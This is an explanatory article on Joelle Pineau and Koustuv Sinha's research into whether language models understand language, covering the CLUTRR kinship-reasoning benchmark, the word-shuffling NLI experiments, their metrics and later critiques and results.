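# Joelle Pineau's co-authored work on what language models understand

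## The researchers and the question they asked

Between 2019 and 2022, Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, published a series of studies with her doctoral student Koustuv Sinha and several colleagues on what language models understand. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict words. By 2019, such models scored close to human level on the standard tests of language understanding. The studies all bear on whether a model with such a score has done what the test's designers wanted to measure.

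*Out of Order* (2020) reports that in July 2019 RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, became the first to pass the human baseline on GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks. On MNLI, one of those tasks, RoBERTa gets 90.6% of the questions right and people get about 92%, according to *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) by Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues. A model could reach such scores in at least two ways. It may work out what the sentences mean, or it may have picked up regularities in the questions that happen to go along with the right answers, much as a student might notice that the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these, since both give the same answers on the same test.

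The models in these studies are small and old by today's standards, but the dispute continues. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) concludes that "the science is far from settled". A few weeks later, in the same magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed how to better measure machine cognition.

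### Benchmarks, labels and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which lets researchers compare systems by a single number. The benchmarks here test natural language understanding (NLU), meaning tasks in which a system must answer questions about a text or classify it by meaning. The gold label is the answer marked correct in a dataset.

Much of what follows concerns one NLU task, natural language inference (NLI). The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. One example of a premise is "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants."

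| Hypothesis | Gold label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are boats close to bars and restaurants. | entailment | If the premise is true, this has to be true |
| The nearest boat is miles from any restaurant. | contradiction | The two can't both be true |
| The boats belong to local fishermen. | neutral | The premise leaves it open |

The premise and the entailed hypothesis come from MNLI; the other two hypotheses are illustrations. Because the three labels appear equally often, random guessing is right about a third of the time.

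NLI stands out among these tasks because of an old idea in the study of meaning, that to understand a sentence is to know what the world would have to be like for it to be true. Someone who knows that about two sentences can tell whether one follows from the other. So a high NLI score looks like good evidence of understanding, at least if the system reached its answers that way.

The models that earned the high scores learn first from a huge amount of unlabelled text (pretraining), then from labelled examples of one task, such as several hundred thousand NLI pairs (fine-tuning). BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa are masked language models, which means that in pretraining they fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Given "I found the keys in the ____ of my coat", a masked language model should put a high probability on "pocket". The GPT models instead predict each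 word from the words before it.

Grammar helps a model fill that gap, since only a noun fits after "the" and before "of". But a system that knew only that "keys", "coat" and "pocket" often occur together would also do pretty well. Statistics about which words occur together, whatever their order, are called distributional information, and much of the later argument is about how much a model can do with them.

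Before a model receives text, software cuts it into units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may be split into subwords. For example, "unnaturally" might become "un", "natural" and "ly". When researchers shuffle a sentence by moving whole words, the pieces of each word stay together and in order.

The last term, systematic generalization, means solving new combinations of rules or parts that were each seen in training. A child who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "hop" mean doesn't need a lesson on "hop twice". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the related notion of systematicity famous in 1988, arguing that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that has stored many separate patterns may handle every combination it was trained on and still fail on a new one.

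### Evidence of shortcuts, 2017 to 2019

Other researchers had doubted the scores before Sinha and Pineau did. In an ordinary dataset, the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, so any shortcut that works in training also works in the test, and researchers have to change the questions to detect it.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang did this for reading comprehension in 2017. They took paragraphs that systems had to answer questions about and added a distracting sentence, one which resembled the question but had no bearing on the answer. Suppose the question is where two kings signed a treaty; the extra sentence might say where two other kings signed a different one. A careful reader ignores it. The systems often took their answer from it, which suggests that they had been looking for a stretch of text that resembled the question. (Jia later joined Sinha and Pineau as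 a co-author.)

For NLI, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2018) tried an even simpler test and hid the premise. The task makes no sense without the premise, since the label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from it. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could still guess many of the labels, because of how the datasets were made. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit requested labels, and they tended to use words like "nobody" or "never" when they needed a contradiction.

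The datasets contain a shortcut, but that doesn't prove that a model given both sentences uses it. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019) came closer to showing that models use shortcuts. They wrote NLI pairs for which it is wrong to answer "entailment" just because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer", although the two sentences share every word. Models that had done well on MNLI, including BERT, mostly answered "entailment" on these pairs.

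On the other side, several groups ran probes, which test what a model's internal representations encode, and found familiar grammatical structure inside pretrained models, including something like the tree diagrams that linguists draw for sentences. In 2021 Sinha and colleagues reviewed both bodies of work in their paper on shuffled NLI sentences and concluded that the question was still unsettled. The two sets of results don't conflict, because a model can hold information about grammar and make little use of it when a benchmark doesn't require it.

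In *CLUTRR*, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) drew a harsher lesson from the same period. They cited the work on distracting sentences and dataset artifacts, along with the dominance of BERT and similar models on the benchmarks, and suggested that the main difficulty in these datasets was learning the statistics of language, not reasoning. The work on distracting sentences and artifacts is strong evidence for this. BERT's success is weaker evidence, because it would also be expected if pretraining had taught the model something about meaning. Telling whether BERT had learned meaning or only statistics requires a test on which the two explanations predict different results.

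### What a diagnostic test adds

Sinha and colleagues argued in 2019 that most NLU datasets mix several difficulties in one question. To answer, a system may have to work out whom "she" refers to, know that restaurants serve food, parse a long sentence and then draw an inference. Researchers then can't tell which step caused a wrong answer, or whether a system that answered correctly drew the inference at all. Their remedy was a diagnostic benchmark, whose builders control what goes into each question and can vary one thing at a time. They modeled it on CLEVR, a 2017 dataset that does the same for questions about pictures.

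One way to get such control is to generate the questions from explicit rules, so that the builders know exactly how many steps each answer takes and which combinations of rules appeared in training. Another is to remove only one feature, such as word order, from an existing benchmark. If the score hardly changes, the model didn't need that feature to achieve it.

Generated stories give researchers control, but they are narrower and odder than ordinary text, and a model may fail because of the oddness rather than the reasoning. A diagnostic result is also little evidence of how often the weakness matters in normal use. A diagnostic test is therefore more useful for interpreting a benchmark score than for replacing the benchmark.

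### The authors and the thesis

Pineau trained in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University and had worked on dialogue systems, the forerunners of chatbots, since the early 2000s. She moved into industry in 2017 while keeping her post at McGill. During the years of these studies, she and Sinha were both affiliated with McGill, the Montreal AI institute Mila, and Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's fundamental research lab. Pineau is now Chief AI Officer of the Canadian company Cohere and still a professor at McGill, according to TIME's *Joëlle Pineau* (2026).

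She supervised the doctoral thesis that ties the work together, *Exploring the limits of systematicity of natural language understanding models* by Sinha (2022), which Sinha defended on November 2, 2022. It joins four papers:

- *CLUTRR* (2019), with Shagun Sodhani, Jin Dong and William L. Hamilton, is a test of reasoning about family relations in short stories.
- *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), with Prasanna Parthasarathi and Adina Williams, is about what NLI models do when someone shuffles the words of the test sentences.
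- *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), by Sinha, Jia and colleagues, moves the shuffling back into pretraining. The other authors besides Pineau are Dieuwke Hupkes, Williams and Douwe Kiela.
- *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022), with Amirhossein Kazemnejad, Siva Reddy, Hupkes and Williams, concerns position embeddings, the vectors that tell a model where in the text each token stands.

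Some of these researchers had a stake in the benchmarks being examined. Williams was the lead author of MNLI, the dataset with the most striking results in the shuffling work. Parthasarathi was another of Pineau's doctoral students, according to McGill University's *Joelle Pineau* page.

In the abstract, Sinha presents the four papers as one investigation through the lens of systematicity. CLUTRR came first, and Sinha traces the models' failures on it mainly to a rudimentary grasp of syntax. The second paper therefore tested word order, which is about the most basic part of English syntax. Models tolerated shuffled test sentences surprisingly well, so the third paper looked for the cause in pretraining, and the fourth looked for the component of the model most responsible. Sinha reads the results as pointing to the "potential distributional nature" of large language models. The word "potential"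 matters because later critics had the most to say about this reading.

Sinha is the first author of all four papers, and in this field the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. The authors make the papers' claims jointly, and Pineau's co-authorship alone doesn't show how she would state the conclusions herself.

### Pineau on reasoning and benchmarks

Pineau has talked about neighbouring subjects in interviews since 2024, but none of the remarks below refers to these papers.

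In April 2024, when she was Meta's vice-president of AI research, Pineau told the Financial Times, in *OpenAI and Meta ready new AI models capable of ‘reasoning’* (2024), that her teams were working out how to get models "not just to talk, but actually to reason, to plan". She was treating fluent language and reasoning as separate achievements. On April 26 she told a lunch audience in Washington, in the Washington AI Network's *Ep. 16* (2024), that generative AI was "still just predicting information", though incredibly rich information. She was explaining the term to non-specialists, not dismissing the technology. In the same conversation she said that ChatGPT had done nothing she thought impossible but had arrived sooner than she expected.

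Pineau's remarks closest to the papers' concerns appear in a mid-2024 MIT Sloan Management Review interview, *Building Connections Through Open Research*. She said that machine learning models are very good at interpolating within their data but "very poor at extrapolating" beyond it. She also criticised people who declare a model ready because its overall performance is 95%, without checking how it does on different groups. She was discussing bias against groups of people, not NLI scores, but the objection to relying on a single average applies to both. In the same interview, she said that she frowns when people call AI a black box, because researchers can trace how information moves through a system. Sinha, in the thesis abstract, refers to the "black box nature" of language models. The two may not disagree, since researchers can follow every calculation in a network without understanding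 what the calculations do together, but the difference in emphasis is a reason not to treat the thesis as a statement of Pineau's views.

After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, Pineau told The Verge that reasoning covers several distinct abilities. The Decoder's *Meta is interested in a different kind of reasoning than OpenAI with o1* lists them as mathematical reasoning, planning, discrete search through symbols, linguistic analysis such as counting the letters in a word, and interpreting images, sound or video. If she is right, results on any one reasoning test, including CLUTRR, should not be generalized to all reasoning.

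On February 4, 2026, Pineau discussed more efficient reasoning, among other research frontiers, in Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Research Frontier*. By then she also had to choose benchmarks for Cohere's own models, and around the same time she described how the company weighs its evaluations in Pioneers of AI's *The “ChatGPT moment” for agentic AI*. Cohere keeps some benchmarks that models have already saturated, to check that a new model hasn't got worse. It looks for progress on others that its models are only just beginning to solve, some of them public and some from customers. It also has people compare models directly. She said there was no perfect answer, and that with general-purpose models it becomes "quite difficult to know what to look at". She said customers' tasks often differ from the field's standard tests, but tuning a model only to those tasks would make it less general.

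## CLUTRR: inferring family relations from short stories

CLUTRR (Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning) is a program that generates short stories about invented families. Each story comes with the names of two people, and a system has to infer how they are related, which the story doesn't state. It chooses from 22 relations, such as "son" and "sister-in-law". To do this, it has to find the relations the story does state and know how they combine, for example that a father's father is a grandfather. It isn't given these rules and has to learn them from training stories labeled with the correct answers.

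By 2019, inference over family trees was already a classic task in inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which programs learn logical rules from examples. Those programs received their facts in logical notation, but Sinha and colleagues made the task harder by putting the facts into prose.

### From a family tree to a story

The program first generates a random family with parents, children and marriages. It then applies 16 rules repeatedly to fill in the grandparents, uncles, in-laws and so on. It picks one relation from the finished family as the answer and works backwards to a set of facts that imply it.

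In the paper's own example, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. He phones his brother, Boyd, because he wants to go out for beers. Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. What are Brett and Jim to each other? The program could arrive at this story as follows:

1. It starts from the answer, that Jim is Brett's grandson.
2. A son's son is a grandson, so it replaces the answer with two facts: Boyd is Brett's son, and Jim is Boyd's son.
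3. A son's brother is also a son, so it replaces "Boyd is Brett's son" with two facts: Frank is Brett's son, and Boyd is Frank's brother.

Only the three facts left at the end go into the story, and the reader has to undo the replacements. Brett is Frank's father, so he is also the father of Frank's brother Boyd, which makes him the grandfather of Boyd's son Jim. The clause length, k, is the number of facts the reader must combine. Here k is 3, and each further replacement would increase it by one.

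The step from Frank to Boyd works only if they have the same father. CLUTRR's rules ignore half-brothers and some other complications of real families that affect the scores a lot.

To get natural prose, Sinha and colleagues showed crowdworkers one, two or three facts and asked for a short story that mentioned all of them without giving away the answer. The workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases, about 19 for each combination of facts. Other workers reviewed them, and the benchmark uses only the 79% that passed. For k above 3 there are too many combinations for people to write out, so the program removes the names from short paraphrases and joins several together. The story about Brett consists of a two-fact passage and a one-fact passage. The program draws new names at random from a list of 300 so that a model can't associate a name with an answer.

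### What the test holds back

Sinha and colleagues held out 20% of the paraphrases for testing, so the wording of the test stories is new to the model. They also removed 10% of the possible rule combinations from training but kept all the two-fact combinations, so a model still sees each individual rule, as a test of systematic generalization requires. They trained models only on short chains (k = 2–3 or k = 2–4) and tested them on chains of up to 10 facts.

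They could also add facts that nobody needs for the answer, which they called noise. There are three kinds, illustrated here with additions to the story about Brett:

- Supporting facts open a second route between people on the chain. The story might add that Frank's mother is Ann and that Ann has a son, Boyd.
- Irrelevant facts lead away from the chain and stop, as when Jim turns out to have a sister, Lucy.
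- Disconnected facts concern people with no link to the chain at all.

### The 2019 results

The text models were two LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word), two networks designed for reasoning about relations, of which MAC was the stronger, and two versions of BERT. They were compared with a graph attention network, which receives the facts as a graph instead of text, with people as points and their relations as labelled links. This network is best seen as a control, since its success would show that the rules can be learned from this many examples. Sinha and colleagues used 5,000 training stories and 100 test stories for each clause length, and averaged the results over ten runs.

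The graph network was nearly perfect on unseen combinations of three facts. The best text model, an LSTM on top of BERT, did much worse. Every model lost accuracy as the chains of facts got longer. Adding four-fact stories to the training data helped all the models, and it helped the graph network most.

For the noise experiments, the authors used chains of two and three facts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

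| Training stories | Test stories | BERT | BERT-LSTM | MAC | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| clean | supporting noise | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| clean | irrelevant noise | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| clean | disconnected noise | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| supporting noise | supporting noise | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| irrelevant noise | irrelevant noise | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
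| disconnected noise | disconnected noise | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The graph network's fall from 1.0 to 0.24 is the most surprising number here. It had perfect facts and had learned the rules, but supporting facts create loops in the graph, and its clean training data contained none. After training on stories with loops it reached 0.98. That version then got only 0.50 on irrelevant facts, which create dead ends. So it too had learned a procedure that fitted the shapes it saw in training. (The paper's text also reports no drop for disconnected facts, which doesn't match the 0.80 in its own table, although that figure varied a lot between runs.)

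Some text models, by contrast, improved when the test stories contained extra facts. With supporting facts, scores rose from 0.63 to 0.71 for MAC and from 0.58 to 0.76 for an LSTM with attention. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the additional sentences revealed details such as a character's gender. If so, these models were partly using hints to narrow down the answers, since gender alone rules out about half of them.

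Crowdworkers got 85% of answers right at k = 2 and 77% at k = 3, but only 41–48% from k = 4 to k = 6. They had up to 30 minutes per story but spent less than a minute and a half on average, so their scores probably reflect effort as much as ability. Trained annotators with unlimited time, pen and paper got everything right, taking about six minutes per story. Neither group tried noisy stories or chains of more than six facts.

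### Reading or reasoning?

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues used the same paraphrases in training and test but still held back rule combinations, and the text models nearly caught up with the graph network. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was reading unfamiliar wording, so the table doesn't show that text models couldn't reason.

This is probably right, but the experiment was less controlled than the main text suggests. According to the appendix, the authors also cut the pool of paraphrases to 20% of its size, so models saw each passage far more often and may have come to recognise whole passages instead of reading them. A separate experiment is more convincing. When the authors replaced the crowdworkers' prose with simple stock sentences, MAC's score on stories with supporting noise rose from 0.65 to 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the graph network. MAC is a fairly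 small network with no pretraining, yet it could learn to combine two or three facts once the text was easy to read.

The appendix also affects how to interpret BERT's score of 0.37. Sinha and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it on the CLUTRR stories, whereas they trained all the weights of the LSTMs and MAC. BERT's well-known benchmark scores came from fine-tuning, which adjusts all its weights. The 0.37 therefore reflects what the classifier could do with BERT's existing summary of a story, which BERT hadn't been trained to fill with information about family relations. Adding a trainable LSTM to the same frozen BERT raised the score to 0.67, so BERT's output contained more of the relevant information than the small classifier could use. The paper doesn't report a result for a fine-tuned BERT, so we can't tell from it how large the gap to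 the graph network would have been with one.

### Faulty stories and open questions

Some of the stories also contained errors. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used GPT-3 only to turn sentences into logical facts, and left the inference to a solver with hand-written kinship rules. When an answer differed from the gold label, they could check whether GPT-3 had misread a sentence or the story itself was wrong. On version 1.0, the original data, their system got just 68.5% of the clean stories right. They blamed this mostly on incorrect paraphrases and on generated families that violated common sense.

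Errors in the prose lowered the scores of only the models that took prose as input. The graph network's input contained no prose, so the errors must account for some of its lead in the 2019 results. The errors are also hard to reconcile with the trained annotators' perfect score, unless the annotators happened to get stories without them.

The CLUTRR team later released corrected code, version 1.3. Yang and colleagues used it to generate 400 stories, and their system answered 363 correctly. GPT-3 misread the story in 21 of the 37 misses, and the data were faulty in the other 16. In one faulty story, the label gives Bruno as Maryann's uncle, but a sentence added as noise calls him her son. A system that made no mistakes would therefore have scored about 96% on this sample.

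Another problem is that, in real families, the stated relations often allow more than one answer. In one of the original paper's sample stories, Charles has a son, Christopher, and Randolph has a nephew, also Christopher. The gold label is that Randolph is Charles's brother. But Randolph could just as well be the brother of Christopher's mother, which would make him Charles's brother-in-law, and that is also on the list of possible answers. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined 4,361 test questions and found 2,307 that were free of the four combinations of relations most open to a step-family or in-law reading. The other 2,054, or 47%, have a label that a reasonable person could dispute. Some of the 2,307 still depend on there being no half-siblings, and excluding those leaves 330, all with only two facts.

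These labels follow conventions that a system can learn by training on CLUTRR, but a general-purpose model has to guess them. Like a careful reader, it would lose points for declining to call Randolph a brother. Jwa and colleagues gave GPT-5 plain lists of facts from 264 questions and allowed it to reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory. It gave the gold label for 44.7% of the questions, and for 89.0% when the prompt included CLUTRR's rules.

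### Where later models stand

The best comparison across models uses CLUTRR's public test file of 1,049 stories, each with 2 to 10 facts. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) ran many models on it once each, and a later version of their paper includes GPT-5. Asked directly, GPT-4o got 45.5% right and GPT-5 got 73.2%. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 got 28.6%, and prompting it to work step by step raised that to 55.2%.

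*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why writing out the steps helps so much. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues looked inside smaller open models that had to complete simple CLUTRR stories in one word. In some of the larger models they tested, the right answer emerged several layers later for long chains than for short ones. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain may need more steps than the model can take before answering.

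The stories themselves may account for some of the 27% that GPT-5 missed. Zhang and colleagues also had models extract the facts and pass them to a solver. Apart from the old GPT-3.5, every model they tried this way, from Llama 3 to GPT-5, scored between 65% and 72%. Such similar scores from such different models suggest a common obstacle in the stories. StepGame, a test about the positions of objects, shows a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues found faults in 107 of 1,000 StepGame questions, and the best systems in Zhang and colleagues' results level off at around 90%.

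In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a small network that learns kinship rules from stories and their answers. Given the graphs behind the public test file, it was right on 1,039 of 1,048 stories (by Mohsenvand's count), and in the other nine CLUTRR's own rules lead to two different answers. Inconsistent rules can therefore explain errors on less than 1% of this file. A similar network that received the prose through a language model with 7 billion parameters got 64.6%. The remaining errors come from the wording, through some mixture of misreadings and bad paraphrases, and nobody can tell how many come from each without checking the stories by hand.

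In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) report accuracy by chain length for two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used step-by-step prompts and their own sample of 3,073 CLUTRR stories, so the results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 73.2%. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated accuracy of an imaginary system that has a 5.5% chance of going wrong at each fact.

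| Facts in the chain | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% loss per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 4–5 | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| 6–7 | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| 8–10 | 60% | 57% | 60% |

The match is close, so a small, steady rate of mistakes is enough to explain the decline, without any special breakdown on long chains. The mistakes could be in the model or in the story.

At least some of the errors come from the model. Chen and Ma checked each step of the written reasoning against a table of kinship rules, corrected the wrong steps and let the model continue from there. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 60% to 75% on the longest chains, though part of the gain may come from supplying CLUTRR's conventions, since the table includes its rules. Three quarters of the errors they caught in GPT-5.4's reasoning were failures to reverse a relation, such as using "daughter" where the chain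 called for "father". Only 16% were mistakes in combining relations, compared with 43–49% for the small models in the study.

Stronger models have appeared since. Mohsenvand used GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, but on textbook algorithms rather than CLUTRR. The highest published score Mohsenvand found for the public CLUTRR test file was still GPT-5's 73.2%.

Even a perfect CLUTRR score would not show whether a model can apply rules of combination in general or only knows a lot about families. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, tested this with 500 family graphs of his own, separate from CLUTRR and without stories. Each problem came in two versions. In one example, the first version said in ordinary words that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is Eric's parent, then asked what Julia is to Eric. The second had the same answer, "aunt", but used invented words and defined them,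 with "wug" for siblings and "nuk" for parent.

All four models did worse with the invented words when they had to answer immediately. Qwen3.8-Max dropped only from 98.4% to 93.0%, Gemma 4 31B from 98.2% to 86.2%, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 64.6% to 29.0%. Some of the drop has little to do with inference, since the definitions make the prompts longer and about half of the smaller Qwen's answers to the invented-word problems weren't on the list of accepted relations. But when Pashby allowed up to 512 tokens of reasoning before the answer, the models could use the definitions, and the gap shrank to less than two points in every model.

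## UnNatural Language Inference: shuffling the words of test sentences

After CLUTRR's artificial stories, Sinha and colleagues turned to the standard NLI benchmarks in a 2021 study and changed only the word order. For example, RoBERTa still answered "entailment" for an MNLI pair about boats and restaurants after they scrambled the premise to "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily" and the hypothesis to "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

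Sinha and colleagues had a philosophical reason for calling this a fault. The conditions that would make a sentence true depend on its grammar as well as its words. A thoroughly scrambled sentence has no grammar, so nothing would make it true or false. It therefore can't entail or contradict anything, and the NLI question has no right answer. A model that uses syntax to get from words to meaning should react somehow when the syntax is gone. They treated this reaction as a minimum requirement, because a model could be sensitive to word order and still know little syntax.

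The weakest step in the argument is the claim that scrambled sentences mean nothing. Most readers could probably guess the original wording of the scrambled hypothesis about boats, and much of the later criticism starts from this weakness.

### Measuring the reaction

Sinha and colleagues described three ways a model might handle scrambled pairs. It could treat them all as meaningless and always answer "neutral". It could fail to decipher them and guess evenly among the three labels. Or it could ignore word order, as a "bag of words" system does, and give every scrambled pair the label it gave the original.

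They fine-tuned several real models on MNLI to see which of these the models resembled, then made 100 scrambled versions of each test pair. They shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately and let no word keep its position. They dropped pairs with sentences too short to have enough different orders, which left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in one of MNLI's two development sets.

For each pair, let *a* be the fraction of its scrambled versions that get the gold label, and let N be the number of pairs. The study's main measures are:

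- Ω_max = (number of pairs with *a* > 0) / N. One success in 100 is enough for a pair to count.
- Ω_rand = (number of pairs with *a* > 1/3) / N. A pair counts if it does better than guessing would on average.
- P^c = the average of *a* over the pairs that the model labelled correctly before scrambling.
- P^f = the average of *a* over the pairs that it labelled wrongly before scrambling but correctly in at least one scrambled version.

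Suppose there were just four pairs, with ten scrambled versions each:

| Pair | Answer before scrambling | Scrambled versions with the gold label | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | right | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | right | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 4 | wrong | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |

Ordinary accuracy is 75%. Ω_max is 100%, because every pair has at least one success. Only pairs 1 and 2 exceed a third, so Ω_rand is 50%. P^c is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or about 57%, and P^f is 30%.

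### The headline figure

RoBERTa-large got 90.6% of the intact MNLI pairs right, and its Ω_max was 98.7%. Sinha and colleagues wrote in their abstract that merely reordering the words could raise the model's score to 98.7%.

This score is much less impressive than it sounds. Nobody could get it on a real test, since picking the successful version out of 100 requires knowing the gold label. A model that guessed evenly among the three labels would also almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries, with probability 1 − (2/3)^100. Sinha and colleagues concede in a footnote that Ω_max approaches 100% as the number of permutations grows.

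The other measures do separate RoBERTa from a guesser. The first three rows of this table are calculated, assuming that the labels are equally common and that the bag of words is as accurate as RoBERTa on intact pairs.

| | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Guessing evenly | 100% | 48% | 33% |
| Bag of words | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% |

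The finding is based on P^c and Ω_rand. When RoBERTa had labelled a pair correctly, it gave the same answer to 71% of the scrambled versions, about twice what guessing would produce. It was also very confident about most of the scrambled MNLI pairs it labelled correctly, which a guessing model shouldn't be.

But RoBERTa didn't ignore word order entirely, since its answer changed on nearly three in ten of those versions. These figures imply an average accuracy of about 67% on scrambled MNLI pairs, compared with 91% on intact ones. The paper's description, "largely insensitive", is a bit strong for a loss of more than 20 points.

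Sinha and colleagues also emphasized the "flips", pairs that RoBERTa got wrong in their original order but right in at least one scrambled order. On average, RoBERTa labeled 38.3% of the scrambled versions of these pairs correctly (P^f). That is only slightly above the third expected by chance, and it excludes the pairs for which no scrambled version worked. Including them would bring the figure close to 33%, so there is little sign that scrambling helped the model more than chance would.

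### Other models and datasets

The researchers ran the same test on networks that predate transformers. They also ran it on a Chinese dataset, OCNLI, and on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool the models of the time. They used models trained on MNLI for ANLI and trained new ones for OCNLI.

| Model and test | Intact accuracy | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c | P^f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 90.6% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% | 38.3% |
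| RoBERTa, Chinese | 78.4% | 98.8% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 33.9% |
| RoBERTa, ANLI round 1 | 45.6% | 89.7% | 36.4% | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| InferSent, MNLI | 65.8% | 90.4% | 71.2% | 84.2% | 35.9% |
| BiLSTM, MNLI | 66.2% | 92.5% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 35.1% |
| ConvNet, MNLI | 63.1% | 92.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 34.0% |

The Chinese result makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to English. The older networks were less accurate than RoBERTa and closer to bag-of-words models, which ignore word order.

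On ANLI the effect almost disappears. P^c is close to chance, and Ω_rand is below the 48% expected from uniform guessing. Sinha and colleagues described the rise from 45.6% to 89.7% as drastically better generalization, but the Ω_max problem applies here too. A more natural reading is that RoBERTa's way of solving MNLI, which works on scrambled sentences, doesn't work on ANLI even when the words are in order.

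On MNLI, the model may have relied on neighbouring words that stayed together by chance. These pairs helped, but the model still gave the gold label 66% of the time on the versions that preserved the fewest of them. Sinha and colleagues then checked whether words had ended up next to their usual kinds of neighbours, such as a noun beside an adjective. The transformers gave the gold label more often when they had, but the older networks did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that transformers might be partly reconstructing the sentence from what they had learned about each word, though they said this needed further checking.

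They also reversed the experiment by fine-tuning RoBERTa on scrambled MNLI pairs and testing it on intact ones. It scored 87.7%, only three points below normal. This result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than any of the Ω figures because it is an ordinary test score and needs no gold labels in advance. However, RoBERTa had already learned from normal text in pretraining.

### Two experts on the same task

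Sinha and colleagues expected people to struggle with scrambled pairs. They asked two NLI experts, one of them a linguist, to label 200 of them. Half came from pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly before scrambling and half from pairs it had labelled wrongly. One expert got 58% right and the other 38%. The researchers concluded that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa.

The comparison isn't fair, because the test used only scrambled versions that RoBERTa had labelled "correctly", so its score was 100% by design. On randomly chosen versions of a similar half-and-half mix, RoBERTa would average the midpoint of P^c and P^f, about 55%, which is between the two experts' scores. Even this comparison may favour the experts, since the versions chosen for the test could also be easier for people. With only two people, whose scores were 20 points apart, the test shows that the task is hard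 for humans but not that RoBERTa is better at it.

### Training a model to notice

The researchers also tried to fix the problem. During fine-tuning they rewarded RoBERTa for correct answers on intact pairs and for uncertainty on scrambled ones. The measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when the model gives all three labels equal probability. In effect, training minimised

−log P(gold label | intact pair) − H(labels | scrambled pair)

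where H is the entropy. One scrambled version of each training pair was enough. Ω_max on MNLI fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%.

Sinha and colleagues noted that Ω_max was still far from 0 and saw room for improvement. But 0 is a strange target when the model has to choose one of three labels. A model that always answers "neutral" gets 33%, and could only score lower by systematically avoiding the gold label. The result of 32.8% suggests that the retrained model slightly preferred one label and picked it for nearly every scrambled pair, since random guessing would have left Ω_max near 100%.

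Noticing that a sentence is scrambled is much easier than using grammar to work out what an intact sentence means. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) trained BERT to give scrambled text an extra label, "invalid". It then flagged more than 99% of fully shuffled MNLI pairs and wrongly flagged just over 1% of intact ones.

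They also gave the retrained model the test by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, in which a hypothesis can reuse the premise's words without following from it. These sentences are grammatical, so spotting scrambled text doesn't solve them. On hypotheses that didn't follow from the premise, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, but only from 2.7% to 11% when it was a complete grammatical phrase within the premise. Learning to detect scrambling helped the model use grammar, but it still failed most of these questions.

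### When the words give away the order

The main reply to the 2021 study is that English word order is often redundant. If a sentence contains "dog", "chewed" and "bone", readers don't need the order to know that the dog did the chewing. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports an experiment in which people identified the subject from the words alone about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. Word order and other grammatical cues were necessary in at most 10–15% of naturally occurring sentences. They matter most when either noun could plausibly be the subject, as in "Ray helped Lu".

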